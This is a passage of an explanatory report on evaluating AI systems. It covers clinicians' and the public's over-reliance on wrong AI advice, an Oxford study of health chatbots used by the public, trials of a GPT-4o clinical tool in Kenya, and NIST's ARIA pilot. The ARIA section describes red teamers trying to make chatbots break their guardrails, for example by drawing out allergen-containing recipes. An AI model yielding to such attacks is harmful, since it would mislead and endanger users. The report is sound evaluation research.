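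The model was also right more often when it had to reason step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave only an answer (75%). The explanations still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the advantage was no longer significant, but this also removed many of the cases where advice could have made a difference.

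People without medical training are easier to mislead. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each saw 12 images, and the AI was right about 10 of them. When the AI was right, its prediction alone raised accuracy by 8.6 points, and the prediction with a language model's explanation raised it by 13.4. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 14.6 points with the prediction alone and by 21.1 with the explanation. The language model's explanations still produced the best average result, because the AI was usually right.

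The same study tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. Wrong AI predictions hardly changed their accuracy, but the physicians had few correct answers to lose, since their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, nevertheless reports the result as evidence that clinicians catch the AI's mistakes. Medical students deferred to the AI more on the same task, which suggests that expertise gives some protection. The physicians gained most from the prediction alone and least from the language model's explanation, though that difference could be due to chance.

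Other experiments with doctors disagree about whether explanations add anything to the prediction:

- In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone, whatever their level of experience.
- Thirty-five neurosurgeons reading brain scans improved from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding explanations brought them to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain, according to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* The review rated only eight of its roughly 50 studies as having a low risk of bias.
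- For decisions about referring patients with possible glaucoma, Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI*, found that explanations generated after the prediction increased over-reliance on wrong advice.

The pattern outside medicine is similar. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with AI advice. Explanations improved their overall accuracy by making them accept more advice, not by helping them recognise errors. The paper also cites a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance but explanations did not improve it further. This may be because people rely on advice more appropriately when they can check a claim for themselves, as earlier work reviewed in the paper suggests. A radiologist can check a sentence about a shadow against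 the scan, but a heatmap contains no claim to check.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that a language model's displayed reasoning should not count as explainability until researchers show that it is faithful (it reflects how the model reached its answer), is useful, and helps people reject wrong outputs. The radiology experiment gives some support for usefulness, but doctors who saw the reasoning were no better at rejecting wrong outputs than those who saw only the answer.

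### Training, warnings and the order of advice

Training doctors about AI might prevent over-reliance if explanations do not reliably do so. A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, enrolled 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians diagnosed six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

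Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the two groups did equally well on the three vignettes without errors, those physicians scored about 28 points lower on the other three. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The course did not prevent over-reliance, but because every participant had taken it, the trial could not test whether it reduced over-reliance.

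Warnings about individual recommendations look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 72 physicians with AI training were given six vignettes with recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations again contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, whose colour was based on the average rating three language models from different families gave that recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

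The traffic light marks which of ChatGPT's answers the physician should doubt, without explaining how ChatGPT reached them. The clinicians in Jabbour's study had to work out which answers to doubt from a heatmap. The traffic light may work less well in practice, because other models can probably detect errors inserted by a researcher more easily than errors they would also make themselves. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot separate their effects.

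Doctors can also be asked to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. In the skin study by Xu and colleagues, showing the AI's advice first generally increased the share of people who were right only when the AI was right. Among physicians who saw a language model's explanation, that share rose by 19 percentage points. But final accuracy was about the same in either order. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors' diagnoses improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Asking the doctor first may therefore reduce over-reliance without lowering average accuracy much.

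### How vignettes differ from practice

These experiments test the third link, how people respond to a system, and none measured harm to patients. They use invented or past cases in which a wrong answer hurts nobody, so participants may take less care than they would with a real patient. Participants also cannot examine the patient, order another test or wait a day to see whether a treatment works, all of which could expose wrong advice. These experiments may therefore overstate the damage that wrong advice does.

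Other features of these experiments could make them understate the harm from wrong advice. Wrong advice is far more common in most of them than it would be from a system a hospital had reason to buy. In Jabbour's study, half of the AI predictions came from biased models. Doctors may become suspicious when they see several errors within an hour, but may stop checking after hundreds of correct recommendations in a row. Doctors on a busy ward also have less time to study a heatmap than doctors taking an online survey.

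*Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment with 27 radiologists that gives some indication of how trust in a system can affect accuracy. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were correct, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The suggestions came from a simulated system, so these rates do not carry over directly to a clinic.

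### Explanations for developers and auditors

Explanations may still reduce harm by helping people other than the treating doctor. NIST says that explainable systems are easier to debug, monitor and audit, but gives no evidence. Two cases described earlier offer some evidence. After researchers found the racial bias in Optum's risk score, they could see how to fix it because they knew the model predicted cost. Evaluators of Epic's first sepsis model had a reason to discard scores produced after a doctor had acted, because they knew antibiotics were among the inputs.

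In both cases the useful information described the whole system, its target or its inputs, rather than a single prediction. Explanations of single predictions have a weaker record. Amsterdam chose an explainable model for Smart Check but found the model's bias by counting wrong flags.

An auditor could still make better use of heatmaps than the clinicians in Jabbour's study did. A clinician sees one patient at a time and has to catch the fault each time. An auditor could look through the heatmaps of several hundred patients over 80, notice that the maps kept highlighting bone, and have the model corrected for everyone. Comparing false predictions of pneumonia in patients above and below 80 would reveal the same bias without heatmaps, but only if somebody had thought to divide the patients by age.

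## Health chatbots that do well alone and less well with users

The doctors in those experiments worked from case descriptions that were already written. People who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms have to decide what to mention and then judge the answer without medical training. In a 2026 poll cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% (about 13% of all adults) said a major reason was that they wanted information before deciding whether to see a health professional. Bad advice could lead some of them to stay at home with a dangerous illness and others to go to hospital with a cold.

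*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help people make that decision. Researchers at the University of Oxford led the study, which appeared as a preprint in 2025 and later in *Nature Medicine*.

### Ten scenarios, three models and a control group

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK in 2024 and gave each up to two of ten scenarios. Each scenario described an illness as if the reader had it and included details of lifestyle and medical history, some of them irrelevant. The illnesses ranged from a cold and hay fever to pneumonia and a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain.

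Participants chose the level of care they needed from five options, ranging from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had revised each scenario until they agreed on one right option. Participants also named all the medical conditions they thought relevant to their choice. This answer counted as correct if at least one condition was on a list compiled from four other doctors' diagnoses.

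Bean and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to four groups, which gave 600 answers each. One group chatted with the language model GPT-4o, one with Llama 3, and one with Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and asked them the same two questions.

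| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | at most 48% | about 43% |

The 48% is calculated from the reported odds of naming a relevant condition, which were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among people using a model.

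People with a chatbot were therefore worse at naming the illness than people without one, and no better at choosing the level of care. The level of care matters more for harm, because it determines whether a sick person gets treatment in time. The models' accuracy fell much less on the level of care than on the illness when people used them, partly because the models alone chose the right level only 56.3% of the time on average.

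The comparison on conditions probably also favors the models, because one correct condition was enough and a longer list was more likely to include one. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, while the models mentioned 2.21 even in ordinary conversation.

### Where the right answer was lost

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with users, or about 69% on average, compared with 95% of cases when they had the full scenario. Users' final answers included a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases. The rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points between the full-scenario test and the conversations, and by at least another 34 points between the conversations and the users' final answers.

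Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully answer.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the user supplied more details. In two others, it focused on a side issue, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. In one conversation, a model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

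Very small differences in wording could also make a big difference to the advice, Bean said in The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage to GPT-4o in very similar messages. GPT-4o correctly advised one to go to hospital at once. It suggested that the other had a migraine or tension headache, and recommended painkillers and rest in a dark room.

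Users then had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. Of the conditions the models mentioned, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of those in users' final answers, so users did only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. Two users trusted the model for human-like qualities, one because it "seemed pretty confident". Such over-reliance was only part of the problem, since users also dropped about half of the correct answers the models gave them.

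### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers often test medical chatbots on exam questions, which is cheaper than running a study with people. Bean and colleagues checked whether such a test would have predicted their results. They gave the models 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions, choosing those that mentioned the conditions in their own scenarios. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for humans.

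For each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the researchers compared the model's exam score with how well its users did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. Exam scores and user results were largely uncorrelated, so the scores did not indicate which scenarios users would do badly on. The comparison was rough because some scenarios had only six or ten matching exam questions.

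A more realistic test uses a simulated user, a second language model that reads the scenario and plays the patient in a chat with the model under test. Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o, told it to behave like somebody without medical knowledge, and ran 300 conversations. The simulated patients did considerably better than people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right level of care in 57.3%.

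The simulated patients were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did. Their results predicted little about which scenarios people would find hard. On scenarios where simulated patients scored ten points higher at choosing the level of care, people scored only two to three points higher on average, depending on the model. Simulated patients' success at naming conditions was unrelated to people's.

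Research on other tasks suggests why. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely frustrated or vague, so the tested systems succeeded more often with them than with people. Simulations can improve. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes simulated users that Naous and colleagues trained on real conversations, and assistants did substantially worse with them than with the usual kind. Developers still need results from real people to check whether a simulation is realistic.

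### Whether stronger models close the gap

Bean and colleagues tested three models that are now old. They accept that newer models would probably do better on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether users would benefit.

Current models still make mistakes on complete cases, though mostly on the side of caution. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 chatbots, nearly all released between March 2025 and March 2026, on 112 psychiatric cases. The chatbots rated 5.5% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, but always recommended care within 24 to 48 hours for those cases. Of their wrong answers, 97% overstated the urgency. Across four pairs of older and newer models, the newer model's overall accuracy ranged from 5.4 percentage points lower to 25 points higher.

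Every message in that test contained all the facts needed for the right answer, typically in more than 500 words. Few people in distress would write such a message. Other tests on written cases give much worse results. *CARE-Bench* cites one in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer service, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes such failures partly to the test's format, which is another reason to study how chatbots perform with users.

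When information is missing, doctors ask for it. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnoses, based on the referral letter and the patient's history, matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A chatbot that interviewed people properly might recover much of what users in the Oxford study left out.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13,917 people who described their own symptoms in the Fitbit app. The researchers, who work for Google, randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Those four were 27.6% more accurate on average, meaning their top five diagnoses more often included the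 one a health professional had given. This is good evidence that interviewing helps, but only 1,228 people reported a professional diagnosis, so the accuracy figures leave out more than 90% of participants, including everyone who never saw a doctor.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 patients at a Boston clinic chat with AMIE, a Google system based on Gemini 2.5, before an appointment. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. A doctor watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety reasons. However, clinic staff had already excluded emergencies, and the study had no control group.

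Both studies scored the chatbot's diagnosis but did not measure whether people understood it or chose the right level of care because of it. Breda and colleagues attribute the poor results in the Oxford study largely to what users failed to tell the models, but more of the failures occurred after a model had suggested a relevant condition, when users left it out of their answers. Even if a perfect interview had raised the share of conversations with a relevant suggestion from 69% to 95%, users who still included only half of those suggestions would have named a relevant condition about 48% of the time, no better than the control group did without a chatbot.

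Stronger models would therefore also have to present their advice so that people act on it. *CARE-Bench* gives an example of how they can fail, in which a chatbot gave a dizzy user relevant medical information but put the question the user most needed to answer at the very end.

### The same model in Kenyan clinics

Another approach is to have clinicians use the model. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice. In early 2025 it introduced AI Consult, a program that checks their work with GPT-4o, one of the three models in the Oxford study. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the program. The team came mostly from Penda and OpenAI, and OpenAI paid for the study.

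Whenever a clinician completes part of the patient's record, such as the notes or the diagnosis, the program sends the record so far to GPT-4o. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell marks optional advice, and a red alert is a pop-up the clinician must acknowledge. Clinicians don't have to remember to ask the model or decide what to tell it, and they have medical training to help them judge its advice. The design therefore addresses both points at which users in the Oxford study lost the right answer.

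Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. The study covered almost 40,000 visits, and independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. By the published figures, the tool prevented a diagnostic error in one visit in 18 and a treatment error in one in 14. These figures imply that clinicians without it made diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits and treatment errors in about 55%.

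In the first month, clinicians who saw the tool's red alerts left almost as many problems uncorrected as those who did not. Penda then appointed colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how their responses to alerts compared with their peers', and the number of uncorrected problems fell substantially.

The raters saw only the written record, so some of the improvement may be in note-taking. If the tool reminds a clinician to write down a symptom, the diagnosis will look better supported even if the patient gets the same treatment. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients took part in the calls.

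### A trial that counted treatment failures

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up randomised trial at Penda, again with GPT-4o. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency or more advanced care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

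Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. But the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, with one clinic accounting for 23% of the patients with the tool and 9% of those without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show a benefit for patients, but it did not rule out a modest one. Independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the tool.

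The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, which was optimistic. If failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors had in the first study, a trial would need about 64,000 patients per group for the usual 80% chance of detecting the drop.

Expert ratings again improved clearly with the tool. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that a clinician recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. As in the sepsis trials, improvements in recorded care were easier to show than improvements in patients' health.

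Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 72% of cases. Clinicians may have left advice unused partly because Penda offered no extra incentives to use the tool during the trial. Physicians in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) also often omitted valuable recommendations from an AI system, and they scored lower than many of the systems did alone.

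### What a chatbot's score can support

AI Consult works from a clinician's notes, so its working conditions are fairly close to those of a test on complete written cases. The benefit still depended on what clinicians did with the alerts, so even when a good test score justified a trial, the trial was still necessary.

A chatbot's score when tested alone supports much weaker conclusions if the public will use the chatbot directly, and it isn't a safe basis even for choosing between products. Alone, GPT-4o chose the right level of care 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3, but the people who used them did about equally well. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but they show that a large advantage in testing can disappear when people use the models.

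NIST defines validity by a system's intended use, which for a health chatbot includes use by worried people who leave out information. Supporting a claim of reliability therefore requires field testing that measures the share of users who choose the right care and compares it with a control group. In the Oxford study, about 43% of people with a chatbot chose correctly, about twice the rate expected from guessing among five options. The control group did just as well without a chatbot, which the 43% figure alone would not have shown.

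## The NIST pilot that tested the same applications in three ways

The Oxford researchers had to design their own comparison between a chatbot tested alone and the same chatbot used by the public. NIST is trying to make such comparisons standard. Its programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), tests each application with scripted prompts, with people who try to make it fail, and with people doing an ordinary task. Trained assessors then judge all the conversations by the same rules.

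*The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) explains that accuracy scores leave out who sees an output, how they understand it and what they do next. ARIA is meant to observe these steps directly, so it covers the second of the four links (from test to real use) and part of the third (how people respond).

So far NIST has reported on a pilot. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications, all of them chatbots. NIST describes the pilot as a demonstration that the approach is feasible, a more modest aim than showing that its scores predict harm.

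### Harmless tasks in place of serious risks

NIST did not want to test chatbots with real personal data or dangerous instructions, so it gave them three harmless tasks that stand in for more serious risks. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, describe them:

- *TV Spoilers.* The application answers questions about a television series without giving away twists or endings. A spoiler stands for privileged information, such as private data, intellectual property or details of dangerous materials.
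- *Meal Planner.* The application suggests recipes and shopping lists that fit a person's diet, allergies and tastes. The task stands for the risk that a system works worse for some groups of users than for others.
- *Pathfinder.* The application helps to plan a trip. The task stands for the risk that a chatbot confidently states something false, such as a three-hour flight from Los Angeles to Sydney.

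Each task has a guardrail, a rule about what the application may and may not tell the user. An application violates it by releasing prohibited content or withholding permitted content. Without the second condition, a chatbot that must not reveal spoilers could comply by refusing every question about a series, which would make it useless.

The three tasks are not equally good substitutes for the risks they represent. A false flight time is a minor case of the risk that Pathfinder represents. A spoiler is further from the risks it represents, because a developer can add a rule about plot endings to a chatbot without changing how it handles personal data or weapons. Meal Planner is the weakest substitute, because a difference between groups shows up only when somebody compares the groups, and the scores NIST has published for this task do not compare them. Schwartz and colleagues say in the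 design document that each round of evaluation will have to establish how well the tasks approximate the underlying risks.

### Scripts, attackers and ordinary users

Model testing checks whether the application does what its developer says it does. The scripts had three prompts for TV Spoilers, eight for Meal Planner and five for Pathfinder (NIST, 2025). The Pathfinder script asks how to get from Gaithersburg, Maryland, to Baltimore's harbour by public transport, and then how the answer changes if a friend uses a wheelchair. NIST kept this level of testing small because it assumed that developers had already tested their applications thoroughly.

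In red teaming, people tried to make the applications violate their guardrails. They might try to get a recipe containing an ingredient the user is allergic to, or driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. They reported how many attacks they tried, how many worked and how much effort the attacks took.

Field testers had an ordinary goal, such as planning a meal that suited their own diet, and could chat for as long as they liked. They then rated the information on seven-point scales, such as from inaccurate to accurate, and reported whether the application had revealed spoilers, suggested unsuitable food or given false travel information. They also said whether they trusted the application and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip.

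Few people took part in the pilot. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a paper by members of the NIST team, reports 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. NIST expected a full evaluation to have hundreds of red teamers and thousands of field testers. The evaluation plan specified that the pilot's field testers would be volunteers from the federal government, who may not be typical of the public.

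### Judging whether an application broke its rule

Seven annotators assessed 508 conversations from the pilot. Four of the annotators judged whether the application had violated its guardrail, using reference material such as plot details of the relevant series. NIST did not tell them which kind of test a conversation came from, although an attempt to trick a chatbot is often easy to recognise.

These judgements turned out to be difficult. The annotators first answered the guardrail question as follows:

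| | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 185 | 49 |
| No violation | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | – |

In another 223 assessments, the annotator made no judgment about the guardrail because of the answer to an earlier question. During calibration, annotators discuss difficult cases and try to resolve disagreements by consensus.

Before calibration, annotators could not decide in 15% of the 741 answers. Of the 630 definite answers, 185 (29%) were violations. Across all 741, the violation rate would be 25% if none of the undecided cases were violations and 40% if all of them were. After calibration the rate was 18%, below that whole range, though part of the drop may come from which conversations the much smaller calibrated set includes. A developer could still report a rate of 18% or 29% depending on which set of judgements it used. Neither figure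 estimates how often ordinary users would meet a violation, because the conversations include those in which red teamers were trying to cause one.

### From individual answers to one score

The Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx) combines the annotators' judgements and the testers' answers into a score from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk. NIST calls the method a measurement tree. Each answer is a leaf, each branch summarises the answers below it, and the overall score is at the root. Readers can trace a high score back to the questions that caused it. NIST's Mark Przybocki says in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that "a single number to characterize the level of performance is often insufficient."

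NIST published scores for three applications, each on a different task. Application A's red-teaming score shows how the calculation works:

1. Annotators answered eight questions about the red-teaming conversations, such as whether the application violated its guardrail, gave out-of-date information or sounded unnatural. The average for these questions is 3.52.
2. The red teamers' own answers to two questions, on successful attacks and irrelevant information, average 2.24.
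3. The red-teaming score is the average of the two: (3.52 + 2.24) / 2 = 2.88.

Field testing works in much the same way, except that the testers' part uses medians. Model testing uses only annotators' judgements, since no person used the application.

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
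| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

In every row, the overall score equals the highest of the three test scores. Greenberg and colleagues confirm that the rule is to take the maximum at the root of the tree.

NIST warns that the scores of different applications are not comparable, because each application did a different task. They are also hard to compare because each overall score is a maximum, and the maximum came from a different kind of test for each application. Application A's overall score describes how it behaved under attack, B's how it behaved with ordinary users, and C's how it responded to a script. The table therefore does not show that A is safer than C.

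### What taking the maximum does to the score

Taking the maximum keeps a good result in one test from hiding a bad result in another. A plain average would give application C an overall score of 4.16 and make its poor result in model testing much less visible. The rule fits NIST's view that a system is only as trustworthy as its weakest characteristic.

It also has a drawback, because two of the three tests have no effect on the overall score. Application C's developer could eliminate every problem in field testing, lowering that score from 2.80 to 0, and the overall score would still be 6.30. A developer who wants a lower overall score has reason to work on the scripted prompts, even if real users have different problems.

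Random error also pushes a maximum upwards. Suppose an application's true score is 3 in all three tests, and each measurement is equally likely to be 2 or 4. The average measurement is 3, but the highest of the three is 4 unless all of them are 2, which happens one time in eight. The overall score would then average 3.75, and adding more tests would raise that average, making the application appear riskier.

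Below the root, the index uses averages and medians, which can still dilute serious problems. Annotators' answers make up half of application A's red-teaming score, and guardrail violations are one of their eight questions, with the same weight as unnatural dialogue. Violations therefore determine one-sixteenth of the score. If application A's rating for violations rose from 3.87 to the worst possible 10 and nothing else changed, its overall score would rise only from 2.88 to 3.26.

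The choice between a mean and a median can matter just as much. Application B's overall score comes from field testing, where the scores for the five questions to testers were 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0. Their median is 5.00 and their mean is 3.33. With the mean, the field-testing score would be 3.46 instead of 4.29, red teaming would have the highest score of the three tests, and the overall score would fall to 3.55.

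Those five answers also raise a question of construct validity. The three scores of 5.00, the midpoint of the scale, are for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying. The score of 0 is for revealing spoilers. Application B therefore has a moderate "risk" score mainly because testers found it only moderately useful. That is reasonable for a measure of validity, but the score is a poor guide to the danger the task represents.

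### Where the three tests disagree

Application A had its lowest score in model testing, and application C had its highest. Anyone relying only on this scripted test would have underestimated the problems A showed in tests with people and overestimated C's.

Part of this could be an artefact, because the three tests do not use the same questions. Several questions about style and content appear only in red teaming and field testing. Under the design document's procedure, annotators answer most of them only for conversations in which they have already found a violation. Scores on these questions hardly vary between applications. In field testing, for example, the score for low-value information was 7.41 for A and 7.42 for both B and C. A question with nearly the same result for all three applications adds little information about any of them, but it raises their scores in the tests that include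 it.

Five annotator questions appear in all three tests: whether the application worked as claimed, whether it addressed the request, whether it violated its guardrail, whether its information was out of date, and whether the user would be dissatisfied. Averaging only these gives a fairer comparison:

| Five shared questions, annotators only | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
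| Application A | 0.72 | 3.04 | 2.13 |
| Application B | 2.29 | 3.74 | 2.88 |
| Application C | 6.30 | 3.41 | 2.84 |

The disagreement for A and C remains. B's changes, since red teaming now gives the highest score instead of field testing.

Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for application C's results. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the application may handle single scripted prompts badly, or the script may not resemble the way people plan meals. The first explanation cannot account for much, because when annotators judged the field-testing conversations, their average on the shared questions was 2.84, less than half of their average for the scripted ones.

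The script seems like a plausible cause. Seven of its eight prompts ask for hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with conditions such as a nut allergy, a budget of $50 or a preference for raw food. The other asks why the ingredients do not include cheese, but an application that received this prompt alone would have no earlier recipe to refer to. With only eight prompts, a few odd ones can also dominate the result, and Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that C's high ratings come from small samples.

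The scripted test therefore probably made application C look worse than it was, whereas the medical chatbots in the Oxford study did far better alone than with users. Because testing without people can make a system look either better or worse than it is, a developer cannot correct for it by subtracting a few points from a benchmark score.

Testers and annotators disagreed as well. The typical field tester of application B strongly disagreed that it had revealed spoilers, but annotators gave it 3.26 for guardrail violations in the same kind of test. Some of those violations may have been cases of withheld information, which the question to testers did not cover. Spoilers are also hard to recognise if you have not seen the series. People who receive a leaked secret or a false medical claim can similarly fail to recognise it, which is a good reason not to rely on users' reports alone. NIST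 planned to measure the gap between what people are exposed to and what they notice, and that measurement may be the most useful result a larger evaluation could provide.

### What the published scores leave out

The index was supposed to cover all seven trustworthiness characteristics and three further dimensions. According to the design document, the pilot would cover four dimensions. The published examples include scores for only one, validity and reliability, so they contain no separate result for safety, privacy or fairness.

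The scores also come without margins of error. The field test had 19 testers in total, so at most 19 people used each application. If four of 19 people encountered a violation, the observed rate would be 21%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6% to 46%. Disagreement between annotators would widen that interval further. Greenberg and colleagues say that, until the method accounts for uncertainty, it is better suited to describing applications than to comparing them. They also list formal validation of the index as future work.

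The published scores are based on questions that don't cover how serious the consequences of a failure would be, although NIST's definition of risk includes the magnitude of consequences. For example, an application can violate the Meal Planner guardrail by giving someone with a nut allergy a recipe with nuts or by producing a shopping list that is too expensive, but only the recipe could put somebody in hospital.

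The pilot did not follow testers after the test, so it did not record whether anyone cooked the recommended meal or became ill. Field testers did state how likely they were to cook it. Those answers give some indication of how people would act on the advice, but the published index leaves them out. The pilot's three scores, each on a different task, cannot show whether the index predicts harm. To find that out, NIST would need scores for many applications that the public already uses and a count of the harms to their users.

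### The planning manual of September 2026

The evaluation plan scheduled a first full evaluation for spring 2025, but even the report on the pilot did not appear until that November. On 18 September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation for a single AI application. NIST ran the pilot for developers who submitted their chatbots, but a hospital or a government agency can use the manual to plan a similar evaluation of its own system, with its own users and the real task instead of a substitute.

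That would remove the weakest part of the pilot's design. A clinic would not have to infer from hamburger recipes whether a chatbot gives safe dietary advice to patients with kidney disease. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), the draft released a month before the manual, has the same aim.

However, local evaluations will be harder to compare. Przybocki told GovCIO Media & Research that future versions of ARIA will let agencies and industries adjust the scores to their own tolerance for risk. Replacing one median with a mean lowered application B's score from 4.29 to 3.55, so two agencies could reach different conclusions from identical conversations. An organisation can limit this problem by setting its questions, weights and acceptable score before the test begins, as the MASAI researchers did with their margin for missed cancers.

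## Safety test scores of general-purpose language models

NIST's pilot gave each chatbot one task and one rule to follow, but the same general-purpose language model may draft contracts, talk to a teenager about depression and run commands on a company's computers. Developers often support claims that such models are safe with scores from safety benchmarks. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, note that these scores appear in the reports developers publish with new models and that auditors use them when they advise on whether to release a model. The scores are a good guide only if they predict how the model behaves in use.

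### From a harmful request to a score

A safety benchmark starts with a list of prompts, usually requests that a model should refuse, such as help with fraud. The model answers each prompt, and a judge follows written instructions to decide whether the answer is harmful. The judge is often another language model, because people cannot read thousands of answers for every new release. The score is typically the share of answers that pass, so a model that gives 40 harmful answers to 400 prompts scores 90%.

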